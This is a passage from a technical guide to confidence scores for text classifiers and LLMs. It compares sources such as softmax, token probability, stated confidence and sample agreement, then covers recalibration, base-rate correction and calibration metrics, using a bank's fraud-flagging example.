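The last layer of a fine-tuned classifier produces a number for each label, known as a logit, which is larger for labels that fit the text better. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of label k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit of label k, and K is the number of labels. If a message has logits of 4 for "fraud", 2 for "dispute" and 1 for "other", the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The highest, 84%, is the confidence score. It requires no extra computation, because the classifier already uses it to choose a label. But the probabilities have to add up to 1, so the score can be high even for an unfamiliar text that fits none of the labels, like the sentence that a classifier misclassified as a restaurant review.

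Monte Carlo dropout tries to detect such texts. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the model's internal units at each step, so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. The classifier reads the same message T times, gives slightly different probabilities each time, and the score is the highest average:

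score = highest value, over all labels k, of (p_1(k) + … + p_T(k)) / T

An ensemble averages in the same way over several classifiers trained from different random starting points. Five classifiers take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. Both methods rely on the passes or classifiers disagreeing about unfamiliar texts, so they fail when all of them make the same mistake.

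In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) compared nine confidence scores on a small multilingual classifier that labels sentences as simple or complex. On texts like those in the training data, the softmax probability did about as well as any other score. Leaving out the 10% of sentences with the lowest softmax scores raised the classifier's F1 (a measure of accuracy that here gives both classes equal weight) from 0.81 to 0.85. On other kinds of text, some in languages absent from the training data, leaving out low-confidence sentences gave smaller and less stable gains. Monte Carlo dropout held up better than softmax on these texts but was much slower, taking 21.12 seconds for twenty passes over a batch of sentences that took 1.60 seconds with softmax.

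Khallaf and Sharoff also tried scores that measure how far a text lies from the training texts in the model's internal representation. On the unfamiliar collections these scores varied a lot, and abstaining on the sentences they flagged sometimes made the results worse, even though such scores ought to be good at spotting unfamiliar texts. Khallaf and Sharoff did not test ensembles.

The study of company names in financial text found a similar pattern. A bank could reasonably start with the softmax probability and run repeated passes only if that score fails on new kinds of messages.

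### Token probability in large language models

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the first token is enough to identify the label, these probabilities give a score directly. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes adding up the probabilities of the different spellings of each label and then rescaling the labels' totals so that they add up to 1. For example, if an LLM gives "Fraud" a probability of 50%, "fraud" 22%, "Other" 8%, and the remaining 20% to words that aren't labels, the score for fraud is 0.72 / 0.80, or 90%.

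Longer labels are harder, because two of them may start with the same token, as "very positive" and "very negative" do. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, scored whole labels by adding up the logarithms of their token probabilities:

s(label) = ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token n)

score of label = exp(s(label)) / sum of exp(s) over all labels

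A label's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. This sum tends to penalise long labels, so some versions divide it by the number of tokens. Cook and Song tried skipping every token that the earlier ones determined. On Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' requests with 77 possible labels, this removed 96% of the steps, and across their datasets it ranked errors about as well as scoring the full labels. Replacing the labels with single letters is faster still, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points on average.

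Another method, P(True), prompts the LLM to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the score. It needs a second call to the model but doesn't change the original answer.

Cook and Song tested these methods on five collections of texts, using eleven LLMs whose internal probabilities anyone can read. Averaged over all the models except the two small Llama ones, methods based on token probability had an error-detection AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for stated confidence and repeated sampling. The choice of method rarely made a significant difference to accuracy.

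In these tests, the models did not write out their reasoning. According to *CLSGen* (2026), token probabilities depend on how the model splits words into tokens and don't reflect all of its reasoning. The second problem matters when a model reasons at length before answering. The reasoning it has written may already point to one label, so that label's probability can be close to 1 even if the reasoning is weak.

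### Stated confidence

Asking the LLM for a percentage along with its label is simpler. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), this cost 1.7 times as much as asking for the label alone.

When LLMs state their confidence as a percentage, they tend to repeat a few values. On a set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight different values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Having so few values limits the choice of threshold for abstaining. Abstaining on 23.6% of the reviews gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but the next available threshold meant abstaining on 39.7%. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* reports between 1 and 13 usable levels of stated confidence across 25 combinations of model and dataset.

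Merdjanovska and colleagues reduced the problem by using the probabilities of the digits to calculate an average score. If the first digit has a 70% probability of being 9 and a 30% probability of being 8, and the second is certain to be 5, the average is 92%, even though the model writes "95%". This produced at least 630 different values on each of four datasets, at no extra cost. On the film reviews, the model could now reach 98% accuracy by abstaining on 28.1% of them. But the method needs token probabilities, so an organisation that receives only text can't use it.

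Stated confidence refers to the label the model assigned, so "Other, 95%" means a 5% probability of fraud. A bank that wants to sort messages by probability of fraud must first convert the scores.

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can depend on how researchers measure it, even for the same answer. Merdjanovska and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.661 for stated confidence and 0.623 for token probability, the reverse of Cook and Song's result. Their figures are averages over four datasets, but from one model. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) found that token probability did better in all nine combinations of three models and three hate speech datasets. Token probability looks like the better default where it is available, but an organisation can easily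 test both on its own texts.

In Cook and Song's tests, asking models to state their confidence using one of five phrases, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", gave the lowest average calibration error of any method (0.150), though its AUROC was at most 0.636. However, Zhang and colleagues found that each method's scores clustered in a fixed range however hard the texts were, so a method appeared well calibrated when the model's accuracy happened to fall in that range. Something similar may have helped the five phrases, because Cook and Song counted "very confident" as 80%, close to the models' accuracy of about 72%.

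### Agreement among repeated samples

Instead of asking the LLM how sure it is, an organisation can ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and count how often it gets the same label:

score = answers with the most common label / number of answers

One way to get a confidence score is to have the model classify the same text ten times and count how often it gives each answer. If eight of the ten answers are "fraud", the score for fraud is 80%. This takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer, and the score can only be a multiple of 10%. The method also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, because ten identical wrong answers score 100%.

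Agreement did badly in the recent comparisons. Its AUROC was not far above chance, at 0.569 with ten answers in Cook and Song's tests and 0.573 with four answers in those by Merdjanovska and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of answers from 3 to 13, changing the examples in the instructions each time, and the results improved but levelled off below those of token probability. Cook and Song used only one setting for randomness, and agreement might have done better with more varied answers.

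*The Score Granularity Gap* used repeated calls more effectively, at least for some models. It asked ten differently worded versions of each question and combined the answers with a logistic regression, a simple formula whose weight for each answer is learned from labelled cases. A related version asked ten narrower yes/no questions instead and produced up to 282 score levels at which a threshold could be set. With the reworded questions, the small model Llama-3.1-8B separated the two classes much better on one task (0.95, up from 0.80, where 1 is perfect) but worse on another (0.79, down from 0.94). Ten calls per message are hard to justify without a test on the organisation's own texts.

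### A separate model that predicts errors

LLMs often fail in predictable ways, so an organisation can train a second, smaller model to recognise those failures. Baan and colleagues recommend this approach. Someone collects the LLM's answers, marks each as right or wrong, and trains the second model to estimate

score = probability that the answer is right, given the text, the answer and any other available signals

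A second model can learn to recognise an LLM's mistakes from signals such as token probabilities, the LLM's written reasoning, or its hidden states (the numbers it computes internally). This second model takes little compute to run, but it needs training answers already marked right or wrong, and it may not recognise mistakes unlike those it learned from.

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a large scale with RMCB, a benchmark of 347,496 reasoning traces (answers with the reasoning that led to them) from six models that anyone can download. The researchers trained the error predictors on answers to 10,000 questions and tested them on other datasets, including 1,138 financial questions and 21,167 legal ones. They checked multiple-choice answers by matching text and had another LLM grade the open-ended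 ones.

| Method | AUROC (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor that reads the whole trace as text | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| The same, with the steps of the reasoning marked | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| Best-calibrated predictor using hidden states | 0.653 | 0.150 |
| Predictor using token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |

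The top two rows hardly support the persistent trade-off between error ranking and calibration that Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe. No method came first on both measures, but the text predictor with marked steps had the best calibration and an AUROC only 0.002 below the highest, a small gap given that results varied by 0.03 or more between reasoning models. More importantly, none of the methods ranked errors well. Complicated predictors did little better than simple ones, and on one medical dataset nearly all the scores were poor indicators of whether the answer was right.

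RMCB is a hard test because the predictors had to score answers to kinds of questions that were absent from their training. A predictor trained on a bank's own messages might do better. The benchmark left out repeated sampling because generating each extra answer takes a lot of compute when the reasoning is long.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models compared

Most RMCB tasks are questions, often ones that require knowledge or calculation. Cook and Song argue that uncertainty in text classification more often comes from ambiguity, so RMCB results may not carry over to it. *MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests classification directly. It uses reports of medical device problems, which the US Food and Drug Administration publishes with labels for what went wrong with the device and the patient. Reports have an average of about nine labels each, out of 1,154 possible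 ones.

The researchers fine-tuned some models on 298,825 reports from 2015 to 2023 and prompted others with ten similar labelled reports as examples. All the models then labelled 10,288 reports from July 2024 to June 2025. To test the confidence scores, the researchers removed each model's least confident predictions first and measured how much the quality of the rest improved. A result of 1 means the improvement was as large as possible, and 0 means it was no better than removing predictions at random.

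| Type of model | Median result | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to write out the labels | 0.57 | 0.54–0.63 |
| Prompted, without reasoning | 0.49 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Fine-tuned to give each label a probability | 0.46 | 0.38–0.52 |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 0.21 | 0.05–0.34 |

Fine-tuned models had the most dependable scores. Some prompted models did just as well, but others did badly, so an organisation that prompts an LLM has to test the specific model it uses. The results for models that write out labels are slightly inflated, because the researchers reported each model's best result from five scores based on token probability. Even the weakest of the five scores averaged 0.52 for the models in the top row, so this choice doesn't explain their lead.

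The models that gave each label a probability were more accurate than those that wrote labels out. They could also indicate uncertainty about labels they hadn't assigned, whereas an LLM that lists only the labels it predicts gives no score for the ones it leaves out. The best choice depends on how much work the organisation wants to defer.

Stated confidence was useless in this test, scoring 0.00 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.01 for Qwen3-235B. Token probabilities scored 0.60 and 0.54, and agreement among five samples scored 0.57 and 0.51. Agarwal and colleagues tested stated confidence on only these two models, and asked for labels and confidence in the same prompt. A single percentage may also have been a poor way to express confidence in about nine labels per report. The result is strong reason to be wary of stated confidence, but it doesn't prove that the method fails on a task with two labels.

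The paper also calls all the models underconfident, but its measure can't show this. The measure includes only labels that apply to the text and counts any probability below 100% as an error, so even a perfectly calibrated model would look underconfident unless it gave every one of those labels a probability of 100%.

### When a vendor returns only text

Vendors differ in whether they return token probabilities, and published accounts conflict. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI among the services that don't, while *LLM-FACETS* (2026) lists it among those that do. Agarwal and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned them but GPT-5 did not. A bank should check the exact model it plans to use, and check again before accepting an upgrade, because the new version may not provide the score its deferral rule depends on.

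| Source of the score | Extra cost | Typical failure | Works with text alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | None | Overconfident on unfamiliar texts | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Many passes, often 20 | Slow; all passes can share a mistake | No |
| Ensemble | Training and running each extra model | All models can share a mistake | No |
| Token probability | Little or none | Ignores doubts in earlier reasoning | No |
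| P(True) | A second call | The model approves its own mistake | No |
| Stated confidence | A slightly longer answer | A few favourite values | Yes |
| Agreement among samples | One call per sample | Repeats the same mistake | Yes |
| Separate error predictor | Marked answers and a small model | Misses new kinds of mistake | Yes, if it reads only text |

Even repeated sampling can depend on the vendor. Agarwal and colleagues could not adjust GPT-5's randomness, although a user can still vary the wording of the question. When a model returns only text, a sensible plan is to start with stated confidence, because it takes little extra work, and to train an error predictor once reviewers have marked enough answers.

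### Recalibration

Even if a classifier's wrong answers tend to get lower scores than its right ones, the scores may still be too high or too low. Recalibration uses labelled cases held out from training to learn a rule for adjusting raw scores to match how often the answers are right. The methods are easiest to explain with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The logarithm of the odds, z, is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when it is below.

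Temperature scaling divides z by a single number, the temperature T:

new z = z / T

The organisation chooses the T that makes the observed labels most probable. If T is 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. Platt scaling fits two numbers:

new z = a × z + b

The second number, b, can correct a classifier that flags fraud too often or too rarely. Isotonic regression sorts the cases by score and fits a step function that never decreases, without assuming a formula for the curve. It merges neighbouring groups when the group with the higher score is right less often. If 80% of answers with a score of 0.70 are right but only 60% of those with a score of 0.80 are, and the groups are equally large, both get their average, 0.70.

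| Method | What it fits | Labelled cases needed (rule of thumb) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | A few hundred |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | A few hundred, with enough from the rarer class |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase | A thousand or more |

Rare classes make these requirements harder to meet. In the worked example, 1,000 randomly chosen messages would include only about 20 fraud reports, too few to fit a detailed step function for high fraud scores.

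Temperature scaling can't change how a binary (two-label) classifier ranks texts. Dividing every z by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. It also keeps each z on the same side of zero, so the more probable label stays the same. AUROC is therefore unchanged, and a score that can't separate right answers from wrong ones still can't after scaling.

With more than two labels, temperature scaling can change the order of messages ranked by confidence. Suppose one message has a confidence of 73% and only one other label scores close to its top label, while another message has a confidence of 85% and ten other labels with much lower scores. A temperature of 2 changes these confidences to 62% and 42%, because a higher temperature raises the probability of all ten other labels. Platt scaling can change the order even with two labels, since b can raise confidence in "fraud" while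 lowering it in "other". Isotonic regression creates ties. None of these methods can add detail that the raw scores lack. If an LLM states only eight different percentages, its "fraud" answers still have at most eight different scores after recalibration.

An organisation should choose a source of confidence scores that ranks errors well, then recalibrate it. In Cook and Song's tests, token probability ranked errors better than the five phrases did. They expected temperature scaling to reduce token probability's calibration error, but did not test this.

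### When the base rate changes

A calibrated score is only right for the base rate in the cases that the organisation used to calibrate it. If a security team knows the share of phishing emails in both its test set and its inbox, it can correct the score with Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds says:

odds that an email is phishing = strength of the evidence in its text × prior odds

The strength of the evidence is how much more often such a text occurs among phishing emails than among harmless ones. The prior odds come from the base rate alone. If phishing emails and harmless emails each read the same in the test set and in the inbox, and only their numbers differ, the strength of the evidence is the same in both places:

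test-set odds = evidence × old prior odds

inbox odds = evidence × new prior odds

Dividing one equation by the other removes the evidence, which nobody needs to know:

inbox odds = test-set odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose a classifier calibrated on a test set that is half phishing gives an email a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. The prior odds of phishing are 1 to 1 in the test set, but 1 to 999 in an inbox where one email in 1,000 is phishing. The corrected odds are therefore 99 / 999, or about 0.099. The corrected probability is 0.099 / 1.099, or about 0.09, so roughly one in eleven emails with this score is phishing.

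To be 99% sure in the real inbox, the team would need a score of about 0.99999 on the test set. Scores in whole percentages aren't precise enough to express that, which is another reason to avoid stated confidence when the class of interest is rare.

The correction also depends on a good estimate of the new base rate. A random sample of 5,000 emails would contain only about five phishing emails, so the estimate would be rough. If the true rate could be anywhere from one in 2,000 to one in 500, the corrected score could range from 0.05 to 0.17.

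The formula fails if the content of the emails changes. A new phishing campaign brings new wording as well as more phishing, which changes how strongly the wording indicates phishing, so the team needs fresh labelled emails. The correction is also meaningless for a raw LLM score, which has no known base rate to replace, so the team has to recalibrate that score on labelled emails first.

### Doubt about the model and disagreement among experts

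So far, every text has had one right label. But suppose a customer writes, "I don't recognise this payment, though my son sometimes uses the card." Three out of five fraud specialists might label it "fraud" and two "dispute". A classifier that gives "fraud" 60% would match that split exactly. It might also give 60% to a message in unfamiliar slang that all five would immediately recognise as fraud, in which case the 60% reflects the model's weakness.

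Baan and colleagues distinguish two meanings of a classifier's 60% score for a label. It can mean that the model is right about 60% of the time when it gives that score, and calibration measures whether this is true. It can also mean that 60% of people would choose that label for this particular text. A well-calibrated classifier can still be wrong about what people would choose, because overestimates and underestimates for individual texts can cancel out within a group.

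They argue that a single set of probabilities can't both describe how people would label the text and measure doubt about the model. They propose using the classifier's probabilities for the first and measuring the second separately, for instance with an error predictor or Monte Carlo dropout. If twenty dropout passes all give "fraud" a probability of about 60%, the model consistently rates the message as ambiguous. If half of them give 95% and half 25%, the average is still 60%, but the wide variation suggests that the model hasn't learned enough about this kind of text.

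This only works if the classifier has learned how people disagree, but most training sets have only one label per text. An organisation can ask several experts to label the same sample, but Baan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many opinions are enough, or how to tell reasonable disagreement from carelessness.

Recalibration can't separate the two kinds of doubt, because its only input is the score. Both messages score 60%, so both get the same recalibrated score. It also can't remove the experts' disagreement. When they split three to two, any single label will contradict at least two of them, and a score above 60% would overstate how many agree.

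More training data may help with the slang. For the message about the son's card, the bank needs a clearer rule. If every unrecognised payment counts as fraud until someone has checked with the family, the specialists have much less to disagree about, and the classifier can learn one answer.

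## Testing the confidence score

Once an organisation has a clear labelling rule and a score for every answer, it can test the scores. It collects cases like those the classifier will handle, has people label them, and compares the classifier's confidence with how often it was right. The arithmetic is easy, but a poor choice of cases can make the result meaningless.

### Choosing the cases

The organisation first has to define the unit of decision, which is whatever it accepts, rejects or sends to a person. If a bank freezes accounts and one customer sends four messages about the same theft, those messages are one case. A law firm that discloses an email together with its attachments should count them as one unit. A security team may judge emails one at a time, but fifty copies of the same phishing email test the classifier only once, so counting them as fifty successes greatly overstates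 the evidence.

The organisation then draws a random sample of the cases the classifier will handle, including those it labels "other". In the worked example, the bank could label all 278 flagged messages and a random tenth of the 9,722 others, then count each message from the second group ten times. This preserves the base rate, but the sample would contain only about two of the 20 missed fraud reports, so the estimate of missed fraud would be rough.

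Specialists should label the cases without seeing the classifier's answers, which could sway them. Their own mistakes limit how low an error rate the test can measure. If they mislabel one message in 200, the bank can't confirm that its classifier is wrong only once in 1,000.

The bank divides the labelled messages into three sets. It recalibrates the scores on the first, chooses a threshold on the second, and measures the result on the third. The threshold that performs best on the second set probably does so partly by luck, and the bank can only tell how much by testing it on new messages. Messages from the same customer should stay in the same set, and the final test should use the most recent messages, because the bank will use the classifier on messages that arrive later.

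Labelled cases are often scarce. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) use cross-fitting so that every case is used both to fit a calibration curve and to evaluate one. They split the data into several parts, fit a curve on all but one, evaluate it on the part they left out, and repeat until they have left out each part once.

An LLM sometimes returns no usable confidence score. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 19 LLMs alongside "decision models", which pick from a fixed list and return a probability for every option. One LLM, DeepSeek V3.2, gave no confidence estimate for 55% of the texts, and the calibration results exclude such texts. That is reasonable in a study of scores, but a bank can't leave out a customer's message. It should count every answer without a score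 as deferred and report how many there were.

The same study shows that a confidence score can be useful on most tasks and still fail badly on one. Jev, a commercial decision model, gave useful confidence scores on most of the 18 classification tasks. But on a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, it gave 78% of the texts a confidence of at least 0.9, and only 38% of those answers were right. Ibrahim and Zaki had expected trouble on a different task, recognising features of Indian English, but Jev had the lowest calibration error on that task of the 22 models in the main comparison. They recommend labelling a small validation set for each new task before trusting any threshold.

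Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues found in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) that, as accuracy improved, calibration got worse on one set of questions and better on another. A bank should therefore report its results separately for each label, each source (app chat, email, call transcripts) and each month.

### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

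Suppose two classifiers label the same 1,000 messages, and each gets 900 right. Classifier A gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. Classifier B gives 800 answers a confidence of 0.99, and 16 of them are wrong. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.95, and 84 of those are wrong.

A reliability diagram shows whether these scores are calibrated. The bank sorts the answers into ranges of confidence, called bins, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones lie below it. Classifier A has one point, exactly on the diagonal. Classifier B has two points below it, one with a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.98, the other with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.58.

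Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A's ECE is 0. B's is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.082.

By this measure A is perfect, yet the bank can't use its score to find errors. If staff have time to read 200 messages, the bank has to pick them at random, and about 10% of the remaining answers will be wrong. With B, the bank can send staff the 200 answers at 0.95. Those include 84 of the 100 errors, so 16 of the other 800 answers (2%) are wrong.

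B's scores are still dangerous if the bank takes them literally. A rule of "accept above 0.90" would accept all 1,000 answers, including every error. If the bank recalibrated B on other labelled messages, the two scores might become 0.98 and 0.58, and the same rule would then work well.

The Brier score measures calibration and the usefulness of the scores together:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

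*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) explains how to split such a score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidence scores. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and for both classifiers it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A's Brier score is therefore 0 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.090, and B's is 0.0275 − 0.0256 + 0.09, or about 0.092. B's score is slightly worse because its overconfidence adds more to the score than its resolution subtracts. Perfect recalibration would remove the miscalibration term and lower B's score to 0.064.

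Two other measures use only the order of the scores. Error-detection AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

error-detection AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half the ties) / all pairs

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, depends on the selective risk at every threshold t:

selective risk = wrong answers with confidence of t or more / all answers with confidence of t or more

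AURC = average selective risk as coverage goes from 0 to 100%

Ties need a convention, and the figures below assume that the bank puts tied answers in random order.

| Measure | Question it answers | A | B | B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | How far is confidence from accuracy, on average? | 0 | 0.082 | 0 |
| Brier score | How good are the scores as probabilities? | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.064 |
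| Error-detection AUROC | Do right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones? | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AURC | How many accepted answers are wrong, averaged over all coverages? | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | How many are wrong if staff read 200? | 10% | 2% | 2% |

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a real pair of scores much like A and B. On 842 test questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, and agreement among ten samples had an ECE of 0.068. But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the overall share of right answers, 28%. In nine of the ten subsets of the data, it never went above 0.50, so a bank that accepted only answers above that level would have accepted none from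 those subsets.

### What the ranking measures can hide

Vendors and researchers use AUROC to mean two different quantities. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), it measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Ciosek and colleagues use it to measure how well a classifier separates the two classes, for example whether it gives fraud reports a higher probability of fraud than ordinary messages.

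The AUROC for predicting fraud can differ a lot from the AUROC for detecting errors. Suppose a classifier gives 100 fraud reports a 95% probability of fraud, 20 ordinary messages 90%, and 80 other ordinary messages 30%. Every fraud report scores above every ordinary message, so the AUROC for predicting fraud is a perfect 1. But if the bank labels everything above 50% as fraud, it mislabels the 20 ordinary messages with 90% confidence and correctly labels the other 80 with only 70% confidence. The AUROC for detecting errors is therefore 0.56, barely better than chance. A buyer should ask which AUROC a vendor is reporting.

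Even error-detection AUROC can improve when a classifier gets worse. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* with an image classifier that was 95.3% accurate on 10,000 pictures. They counted the 300 least confident correct answers as wrong. Accuracy fell to 92.3%, but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981 because the new errors were easy to spot. AURC correctly got worse, by 38%. AUROC is therefore a fair way to compare two scores for the same set of answers, but not to compare classifiers that make different mistakes.

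AURC has a weakness of its own, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace to errors with very high confidence. Such an error counts at every level of coverage, and at low coverage there are few right answers to dilute it. Among 1,000 answers, an error with the highest confidence adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in 500th place. Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC, which divides the accepted errors by all cases instead of only the accepted ones. The top error then counts about twice as much as the one in 500th place. For a classifier with a given accuracy,

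AUGRC = (1 − error-detection AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

This gives 0.050 for A and 0.018 for B. In practice, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which three of 13 confidence scores ranked highest on five of six image datasets. In one comparison, the most confident "errors" were mostly ambiguous or mislabelled pictures, so AURC may penalise a classifier for labelling mistakes.

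Both areas average over levels of coverage that a bank would never use, such as accepting 5% of messages. They help with comparing methods in general, but a bank with a fixed number of staff learns more from the two figures in *LitCab* (2023): accuracy at a chosen coverage, and the highest coverage that reaches a chosen accuracy. For B, accuracy at 80% coverage is 98%.

### How calibration measures mislead

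ECE depends on how answers are binned. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), changing from 10 bins to 20 altered GPT-5.2's ECE by about 13% of its value on one test. The model's answers clustered on scores such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin boundary moved many answers into a different bin. The number of bins doesn't always affect the conclusion. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tried between 5 and 25 bins and always found worse calibration in other languages than in English. But the choice of bins can change which model looks better. With bins of equal width, Claude Sonnet 5's median ECE was less than half of Jev's (0.075 against 0.157), but when Ibrahim and Zaki switched to bins with equal numbers of texts, Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Jev.

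Wide bins can also hide errors that cancel out. If 500 answers scored 0.91 are right 96% of the time and 500 scored 0.99 are right 94% of the time, a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 has an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.95. The ECE is 0, even though every score is off by five percentage points.

Averaging over a bin can hide overconfidence, which matters most near the thresholds organisations set. In Ding and colleagues' image classifier, average confidence and accuracy differed by only about 2 percentage points in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, because most of those answers had a confidence above 0.98 and were nearly always right. But only half the answers between 0.90 and 0.91 were right, and a bank that checked only the whole bin before accepting everything above 0.90 would have missed this.

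Narrower bins are only a partial solution, because each contains fewer cases and its accuracy is therefore less certain. Ding and colleagues adapt the width of each bin to the number of cases around it. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. For scores with only a few values, such as an LLM's stated percentages, using one bin per value is simpler and avoids grouping cases with different scores.

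The average can also hide errors in a rare class. Suppose the bank's classifier gave all 278 of its fraud flags a confidence of 95%, although only 65% of them are right, and its "other" answers were perfectly calibrated. The flags are 2.8% of the answers, so the ECE would be 0.028 × 0.30, or about 0.008. The ECE would look excellent even though the fraud desk was acting on scores 30 percentage points too high. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) recommends calculating the error separately for the cases in each class. The bank should also calculate it for each label the classifier assigns, because a clerk who sees a flag doesn't yet know the true class.

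With small samples, ECE tends to be too high. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will, by chance, get slightly more or fewer answers right than its scores predict, and every such gap adds to the ECE. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured one model's ECE on random subsets drawn from 771 sentences. The average was 0.263 for subsets of 50 sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.038, and 0.240 for subsets of 500, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The subsets of 500 overlap heavily, so their standard deviation is too low.

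*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) gives a practical way to check whether an expected calibration error (ECE) could be due to chance. It keeps each answer's confidence but decides at random whether the answer is right, so an answer at 80% confidence has an 80% chance of being right in each simulation. It repeats this 300 times, calculates the ECE each time, and finds the value that 95% of the results fall below. A real ECE below that value could be due to chance alone. This was true of two of the four groups of answers in the paper's example, so there was no good reason to call either group overconfident or underconfident.

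The Brier score needs no bins, but its versions have different ranges. One version uses only the confidence in the chosen label and can't exceed 1, while another adds up the squared errors for every label and can reach 2. Ibrahim and Zaki's results seem to mix the two, since some of the decision models' scores are above 1. Jev's median Brier score of 0.539 therefore can't be compared with Claude Opus 5's 0.201.

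Brier scores from different sets of cases aren't comparable either. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese (0.419) but nearly its best Brier score outside English (0.196). Most of its Chinese answers were wrong, and uniformly low confidence in wrong answers produces a low (good) Brier score.

### Putting bounds on calibration error

An ECE is an estimate, and someone who has to approve a system may want a guarantee that the true calibration error is below some limit. Such a guarantee is very hard to get because the true error depends on a curve that gives the accuracy at every possible score, and a finite sample never reveals the whole curve. Ciosek and colleagues point out that without some assumption about the curve's shape, no method can provide the guarantee, however much data there is.

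They offer two ways around this for classifiers with two labels. The first assumes that the curve doesn't go up and down too much, which is plausible if higher scores generally mean a higher chance of the class of interest. The second adds a small random amount to every score, which forces the curve to be smooth. In three tests, two of them on text, random changes of around 0.016 hardly affected how well the classifier separated the classes. The method then estimates the curve on one part of the data, measures the gap on another, and adds a margin to cover all the possible errors.

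The resulting bound holds for any sample size, but Ciosek and colleagues needed about 10 million cases to bring it within about 0.01 to 0.02 of the true error. In their simulations, ordinary ECE did very well on three of four artificial classifiers, but on the fourth it stayed wrong no matter how many cases they added.

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses squared gaps instead. Squaring a bin's average gap turns random noise into apparent error, because a square is never negative. The paper multiplies the gaps of different cases in the same bin, so the noise cancels out on average, then calculates a confidence interval for the result.

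Few banks have 10 million labelled messages, and most don't need a guarantee about the whole curve. A clerk who freezes accounts at a score of 90% needs to know how often flags with that score are right. If 90 out of 100 such flags were right in the test, a standard 95% interval for the true share runs from 82% to 95%. The bank can calculate this interval for each group of scores it uses, as long as it fixed the groups before seeing the test results.

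### How many cases a claim needs

Selective risk at a fixed threshold is also a single proportion, so a bank can put a firm upper limit on it with far fewer cases. Suppose the true error rate among auto-decided cases is p. The chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)^n. If the bank finds none, it can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is under p once this chance is 5% or less:

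n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

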